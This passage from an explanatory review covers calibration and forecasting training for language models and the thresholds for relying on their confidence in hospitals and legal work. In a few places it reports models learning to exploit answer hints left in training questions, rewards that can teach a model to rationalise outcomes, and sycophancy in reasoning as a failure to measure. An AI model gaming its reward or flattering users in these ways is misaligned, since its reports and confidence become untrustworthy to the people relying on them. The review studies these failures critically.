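| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training a small model with ReMax closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market, and the trained model outperformed o1, a much larger model from 2024. The market was still far more accurate than either model.

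In a simulation, the trained model bought one share on every question at the market price plus a cent and made $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can profit against a more accurate market if it is right often enough about which prices are too high or too low, so the forecasts may have contained some information that the price lacked. But the profit is about four cents per bet, and the simulation assumes that a share was always available at the quoted price.

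Standard GRPO also produced the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec explained, with 39% of forecasts below 10% or above 90% and many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, only 8% were that extreme, but some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. Turtel and colleagues reduced both problems by adding penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations. They also showed the model each question only once, because a second pass would have let it learn the outcomes.

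### Later forecasting models

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used the log score as the reward to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions that a program had written from news articles. They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site, so the test questions differed from the training questions in source as well as date. The Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. Qwen3-235B, a model seven times as large, had a Brier score of 0.211 without this training.

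The original model was hardly better than always stating 50%, so some of the gain may come from learning simple regularities, such as how often such events happen. The comparison didn't include a forecaster that always states this base rate, or Metaculus's own crowd, so the result is harder to interpret than the one on Polymarket. All four researchers, and three of the five behind the Polymarket experiment, work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose system generated the questions. An independent replication would therefore be valuable.

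Some test answers may also have leaked into Qwen3's training data. The test forecasts begin in February 2025, but Qwen3's weights came out in April 2025, and its developer didn't say when the training data ends. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, asked the Qwen3 models for that date and got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. They avoided this problem in their own test by training on events up to April 2025 and testing on events from May to August. The original Qwen3-32B's poor score on Metaculus suggests that it hadn't learned many of the answers, so any leakage there was probably small.

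Chandak and colleagues used open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. A model that reasons badly can still be rewarded on about half of yes-or-no questions, but it will rarely guess the right name. Starting from about 248,000 news articles, they had language models write questions, discard unclear ones and remove hints about the answer, which left 52,000 questions. When they left the hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for them.

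They added an extra reward for correct answers to RLCR's reward. RLCR alone discouraged the model from exploring on hard questions, and rewarding only accuracy damaged calibration. The reduced exploration fits RLCR's weak reinforcement of rare correct answers. Under RLCR, a correct answer at 10% confidence earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one. An extra reward of 1 would raise that difference to 1.2.

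OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, reportedly matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Its calibration also improved on several benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This second result matters most for transfer, because a model that trains on forecasts and improves on later ones has shown transfer to a later time but not to a different type of task.

Researchers can also remove the risk of leakage by waiting for events to happen. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks a model unresolved questions, waits for the outcomes and rewards the model based on its Brier score. Over eight consecutive days of training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. Such a short period favours questions that resolve quickly, and skill at those may not extend to questions about the next five years.

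*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that OpenForecaster has not been tested with real money or in tournaments against expert forecasters. It also warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome. If an unlikely event happens, GRPO reinforces whichever response gave that event the highest probability, including all of its reasoning, however poor.

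### Transfer between measures of truth-seeking

Forecasting has an answer key that arrives late. Many questions that call for truth-seeking have none, and the most ambitious attempt to test transfer to them is *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the post from January 2026 that supplied the Copernicus example. The post lists seven ways in which a model can fail to seek the truth, with a measure for each:

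| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | Rating by a model judge |
| Avoiding conclusions that might offend | Rating by a model judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | Rating by a model judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether changes in belief are predictable from the starting belief (the Martingale score) |
| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether reasoning gets worse when the user supports a false answer |
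| Inconsistent beliefs | Whether another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers |
| Lack of predictive power | Whether a response helps another model predict what a web search will find |

The researchers consider the first six measures promising. The measure of predictive power failed because different predictor models disagreed about which responses were useful. The best model judge used a form of debate, and its ratings correlated moderately (0.595) with human ratings on hard conceptual questions. The researchers caution that this agreement may not hold when a model is trained against the judge.

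They then tried three ways of improving models:

- **Consistency.** The model answers a set of questions, then answers each one again with all its other answers in view. Repeating this favours answers that fit together. It needs no labels and no change to the model's weights. It made models less inclined to avoid offensive conclusions.
- **Coverage.** The researchers list the considerations in a human-written answer, and the reward is the share of them that the model mentions. The model loses nothing for raising other points or reaching a different conclusion, so the human answer needn't be right.
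- **Brier reward.** The model forecasts events and earns the negative Brier score.

Coverage training produced large gains on other subjects and other measures, mostly by teaching the model to reason at much greater length. The trained model also began to lay out its answers as forecasting reports with probabilities, although the training did not require this. But the researchers had the impression that it became better at thinking of considerations, not at judging them. This is because the reward, like a count of supported claims in a biography, rises with every relevant point and never drops when the model makes a bad one.

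The Brier reward improved forecasts of the kind used in training, both in calibration and in separating likely events from unlikely ones. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the separation but made calibration worse. The Brier reward also made the model more likely to state unwelcome conclusions. Applying coverage training and then Brier training worked poorly, although the two might seem complementary because coverage training helps a model gather considerations and Brier training helps it weigh them.

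In about half of the combinations, training on one measure did not improve another or made it worse. Only two pairs showed substantial transfer, each within one subject. Training for consistency reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy improved consistency on forecasting questions. The researchers also compared system prompts, averaging each prompt's results over about ten models, and found no correlation between a prompt's accuracy in forecasting and its accuracy in judging academic papers. They conclude that truth-seeking is a cluster of separate skills, so developers will have to measure and train several of them.

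A failure rate of one half is roughly what chance would produce. If training on one measure had no effect on another, random variation would still make about half the results look slightly better and half slightly worse. The post doesn't report enough about the size and reliability of each result to tell whether the training partly succeeded or the results were due to chance.

Some of its claims are also hard to reconcile. It reports that no training setup improved accuracy on forecasting questions, but then reports a significant gain in forecasting from the Brier reward. The first claim may concern only models trained on something else, or accuracy rather than Brier score. The two pairs that transferred also don't include the large gains from coverage training. And it checks the consistency measure against ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Those votes are a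 weak standard for truth, because reward models trained on people's preferences tend to favour confident answers.

The post describes the work as a first step and warns against treating it as conclusive. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* introduces an early test version of the code, which other researchers could use to repeat the comparisons. Until they do, the post is stronger evidence that we can't assume these skills transfer than that they don't.

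### Questions that nobody can check

Some questions, like whether a research plan is sound, may have no agreed answer for decades. If a model states 80% confidence in its answers to such questions, nobody can check whether about 80% of them are right. The only evidence of its calibration on them comes from similar questions that people can check.

Some of these neighbours are questions that were once open. A tester can take a scientific dispute that an experiment settled after the model's training data ended, give the model the evidence from before the experiment, and score its probability against the result. Others are smaller claims on which the larger question depends, such as whether the next trial of a drug will succeed. The tester would then measure how calibration changes from close neighbours to distant ones. RLCR's ECE on new subjects averaged 0.21, but it was 0.06 on trivia and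 0.34 on obscure facts. For a subject that nobody can check, 0.34 is a safer guide than the average, and how cautious to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

The questions that people can check may also be easier than the rest, since people tend to settle the easier ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 70% of hard ones, and that easy questions make up nine-tenths of the checkable questions but only one-tenth of the uncheckable ones. The model is then right on 88% of checkable questions and 72% of uncheckable ones. If it states 88% confidence on every question, it will appear perfectly calibrated in tests, which can only use checkable questions, but it will be overconfident by 16 percentage points on the rest.

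Consistency tests don't require known answers, so they can be applied directly to these questions. They can reveal a fault, such as a model giving 70% to each of two theories that can't both be true, but they can't establish that a consistent set of beliefs is correct. Performance on a neighbouring question can also be poor evidence of performance on the question itself, even when the two are close in subject. In 1543, for example, Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions about equally well, so a model could have earned an excellent score for forecasting the next year's positions while being certain that the Earth stood still.

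## Judging readiness for high-stakes decisions

A hospital that wants to act on a model's most confident answers needs to know how often those answers are wrong. Average calibration is a poor guide to this, because those answers may be a small share of the total.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 980 are perfectly calibrated. It states 99% confidence in the other 20, and 10 of those are wrong. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 49 percentage points in that group, but the group is only 2% of the answers, so it adds only about 0.01 to both the ECE and the Brier score. Someone who acts only on the 99% answers will be wrong half the time, even though most developers would be pleased with an ECE of 0.01.

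Grouping can hide the problem completely. When ECE uses ten groups, all confidences above 90% fall into the same group. If the model also gives 196 answers at 95% confidence and gets them all right, the group's average confidence and accuracy are both 95.4%, so the group adds nothing to ECE. The hospital therefore needs to measure accuracy at the confidence levels where it plans to act.

### How many cases a strong claim needs

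Suppose the hospital wants an error rate below 1% among the answers it acts on. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So about 300 error-free cases are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, n error-free cases support an upper limit of 3/n, so 30 cases support a limit of only 10%, and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000. If there is a single error, the 1% limit takes about 475 cases instead of 300.

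Only answers above the threshold count. If the model is that confident about one patient in ten, the hospital needs 3,000 patients to collect 300 cases. The cases should also be independent, so 300 sentences from 20 reports are weaker evidence than 300 sentences from 300 reports. The hospital must choose the threshold before it looks at the results, because the calculation doesn't hold if it tries many thresholds and keeps one that happens to have no errors.

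### A worked example

An emergency department is considering a model that reads patients' notes and test results, names a diagnosis and states its confidence. For each patient, the department can act on the diagnosis or wait for a specialist's review. It assigns a loss of 1 to a review, including the delay, and a loss of 50 to a wrong diagnosis. By the same rule as for abstention, acting has the lower expected loss when the chance of error is below 1/50, so the confidence threshold is 98%. If a patient may have a burst appendix and the delay raises the loss from a review to 5, the threshold falls to 90%.

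This assumes that specialists are always right. If they are wrong about 1% of patients, the average loss from a review is 1.5 units and the usual threshold falls to 97%.

The department keeps the 98% threshold and runs the model on 2,000 of its own recent patients whose final diagnoses it knows. The model is at least 98% confident about 1,000 of them:

| Age | Patients above threshold | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
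|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 850 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 70 and over | 150 | 7 | 4.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

The overall error rate is below the 2% limit, and its 95% upper confidence bound is just below it too. But the rate for older patients is more than twice the limit, so the department decides to send all of them to a specialist. Reviewing all 2,000 patients would cost 2,000 units. Acting on every confident diagnosis would cost 1,600 units (1,000 reviews and 12 errors). Reviewing the older patients as well lowers the cost to 1,400 units (1,150 reviews and 5 errors).

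If the department checks many subgroups, one in twenty may look bad by chance. It should choose the groups in advance or confirm a surprising result on new patients. It should also check answers just above the threshold separately, because diagnoses at 98% confidence could be wrong 5% of the time while those at 99% keep the overall error rate low.

The department must repeat the test when the model, its prompt or the mix of patients changes. It also needs enough specialists for the 1,150 reviews. If they can handle only 800, the other patients wait longer, the delay does more harm, and the department may have to lower the threshold. Some abstentions don't need a specialist, though. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information about a patient from handing the case to a clinician. If the model abstains because a blood test result is missing, the patient may only need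 the test.

### Clinical models trained to state confidence

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for a task much like the one in the example, using hospital records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The model plays two roles. In the first, it names the most likely diagnosis and states its confidence from 0 to 10, with the log score as its reward, as in Rewarding Doubt. In the second, it reads that estimate and either orders another test or gives a final diagnosis. It earns a reward for a correct diagnosis, minus a penalty for each test based on the test's price.

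Training raised the accuracy of the working diagnosis from 75.7% to 81.9% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.069 to 0.037. The average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. Final diagnoses were right for 93% of appendicitis patients but only 74% of pancreatitis patients. An ECE pooled across diseases could hide this difference.

It's unclear how much the calibration training contributed. In a version without test costs, removing the first role lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%, but this removed the training in naming diagnoses along with the training in confidence.

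The records also make the task easier than emergency medicine. Every patient had one of four diseases, and the prompt listed all four. An emergency patient with abdominal pain may have something else, in which case the right confidence in each of the four is close to zero. The researchers had results only for tests the patients' doctors had ordered, so when the model requested any other test, it had to choose a different action.

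In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, the same group (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports and state its confidence in them. They again used the log score, worked with real X-rays, and had a language model compare each report with the radiologist's. ECE fell from 0.64 to 0.11 for whole reports, but only from 0.44 to 0.24 for single sentences, where the AUROC was 0.63.

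The sentence results contain a real case of dangerous errors that an average hides:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,317 | 42% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 2,106 | 56% |
| 10 out of 10 | 53 | 64% |

Sentences with higher confidence were generally better. But more than a third of the 53 sentences with the highest confidence lacked support, and this group accounts for only about 0.003 of the ECE. Some of the unsupported sentences may be true findings that the radiologist left out. The group is also too small for a precise estimate, and the true rate of support could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 75%.

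On a second set of X-rays that the model hadn't trained on, ECE for whole reports was only 0.03. Three raters judged 50 reports sentence by sentence. The model's confidence separated reports with only acceptable sentences from the rest with an AUROC of 0.61, not far above chance. The paper calls confidence and clinical judgement well aligned, which overstates that result. The confidence for a whole report predicts a quality score between 0 and 1, so a doctor shouldn't read 80% as an 80% chance that the report has no errors.

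### When none of the options is right

A model that chooses from a list of diagnoses or court rulings can be well calibrated as long as the list contains the right answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests what happens when the right answer is missing. The model reads 5,314 passages from US court opinions and chooses which ruling the court was citing in each. Every list of options includes "none of these", and for 1,670 passages Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case.

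The test included Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe trains it by reinforcement learning to match its probabilities to outcomes. When the correct ruling was missing, Jev chose a wrong one 30% of the time, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 86% for GPT-4o-mini. But Jev answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the correct ruling was present, compared with 4% for Gemini. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training details, and the models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of Jev's caution comes from its reward.

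Demir also trained Qwen3-8B on the correct answers. The model's ECE was only 0.02, but it chose a wrong ruling 38% of the time when the right one was missing. Even with a model this well calibrated, a law firm would need to set a threshold rather than always accept the top choice.

Combining models can reduce errors, but it can also add unnecessary reviews. Gemini alone chose a wrong ruling in 18.4% of cases. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second decision model agreed, this fell to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 100 passages, the check prevents nine wrong citations and adds about ten unnecessary reviews. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, ignoring the small cost of running the second model. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio. If a wrong citation is ten times as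 bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person.

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a comparison of two versions of Jev with 21 other models on 15 medical datasets. Most of the models were poor at noticing that the right answer was missing and at using an option to abstain. Jev's accuracy also varied greatly by task. It was above 94% on a dataset drawn from the same hospital records of abdominal patients, but between 21% and 28% on one numerical dataset, where always choosing the most common answer would have been right 54% of the time.

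### Exam questions and changed inputs

Much of the remaining medical evidence comes from exam questions and from models that researchers prompted but didn't train. It can still show where pooled figures mislead. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties. Average ECE ranged from 0.04 for skin diseases to 0.14 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that range is chance, because each specialty had so few questions, but a hospital can't assume that good calibration in one specialty extends to another.

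In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test on China's nurse licensing exam, four models stated a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 for 88% to 94% of their wrong answers. A reviewer who checked only the answers below 8 would have caught 2 of DeepSeek V3's 35 errors.

Changes to the input can also alter how often a model abstains. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) used dialogues derived from health records to ask four models 1,500 questions about facts missing from a patient's record. The models correctly declined to answer between 88% and 99% of the time when they were given only the last visit, but between 70% and 91% when they were given the full record. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), adding a few examples to the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's abstention rate on medical questions from 22% to 1%. A hospital that starts supplying longer records or edits its prompt therefore needs to test its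 threshold again, even if the model is the same.

### What people do with a confidence number

A threshold can control what a model shows, but not how people use it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had people answer reasoning questions, then revise their answers after seeing a model's. Some participants also saw the model's stated confidence. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding its confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy further, but people's overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 when they saw only the answer. Because the models were overconfident, the experiment shows the harm of a misleading number but didn't test whether a calibrated one would help.

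Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested calibrated forecasts from a small neural network rather than a language model. Participants saw forecasts of rain or loan repayment and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Calibration alone didn't bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. Their decisions did move closer when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated numbers for the way people tend to perceive probabilities. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, for example, the system shows 90% when the calibrated forecast is 80%. None of the versions changed how much people said they trusted the system.

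The adjustment has a serious drawback for high-stakes use, because a hospital with a threshold of 90% would act on diagnoses that are right only 80% of the time. Following a forecast more closely also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Still, there is some evidence for both approaches. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating a model's confidence improved people's final accuracy. Boie and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance on its answers.

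### When the model hands over the decision

The worked example assumed that specialists would judge the deferred patients as well as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The cases were based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. The model was a diagnostic classifier, not a language model. For some clinicians, the researchers used the true diagnoses to identify and withhold the model's wrong predictions, and displayed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. They also withheld a few correct predictions to make the system more realistic.

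These were the results for treatment decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld:

| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did alone. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians. Training might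 reduce the problem, but a hospital should measure how well its staff handle cases without a prediction before it relies on them as a safeguard.

Good calibration could also encourage people to rely on a model where it fails. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 2% of patients, and a doctor who checks every diagnosis catches half of the errors, so 1% of patients end up with a wrong diagnosis. After months of reliable answers the doctor stops checking, and the figure rises to 2%, which may be acceptable given the time saved. Then the hospital starts admitting a new group of patients, and the model misdiagnoses 20% of them. Without checks, 20% of that group end up with a wrong diagnosis instead of 10%.

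None of these experiments could detect such a gradual change. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw six cases with the model, and the participants in Nizri and colleagues' study saw twenty forecasts. However, the drop from 62% to 50% shows that wrong predictions can mislead trained clinicians even on first use.

No study described here tests a calibration-trained model in real high-stakes use, where its stated confidence affects what happens to a patient or client. The two clinical models from Bani-Harouni's group worked on stored records, and Demir's legal test used passages from past opinions. The experiments with human participants used either other kinds of model or language models without calibration training. A hospital could start testing this by running a calibration-trained model on new patients without showing clinicians its output. If it performed well, the hospital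 could show the model's confidence to a random half of its clinicians and compare outcomes for all patients, including those the model deferred.
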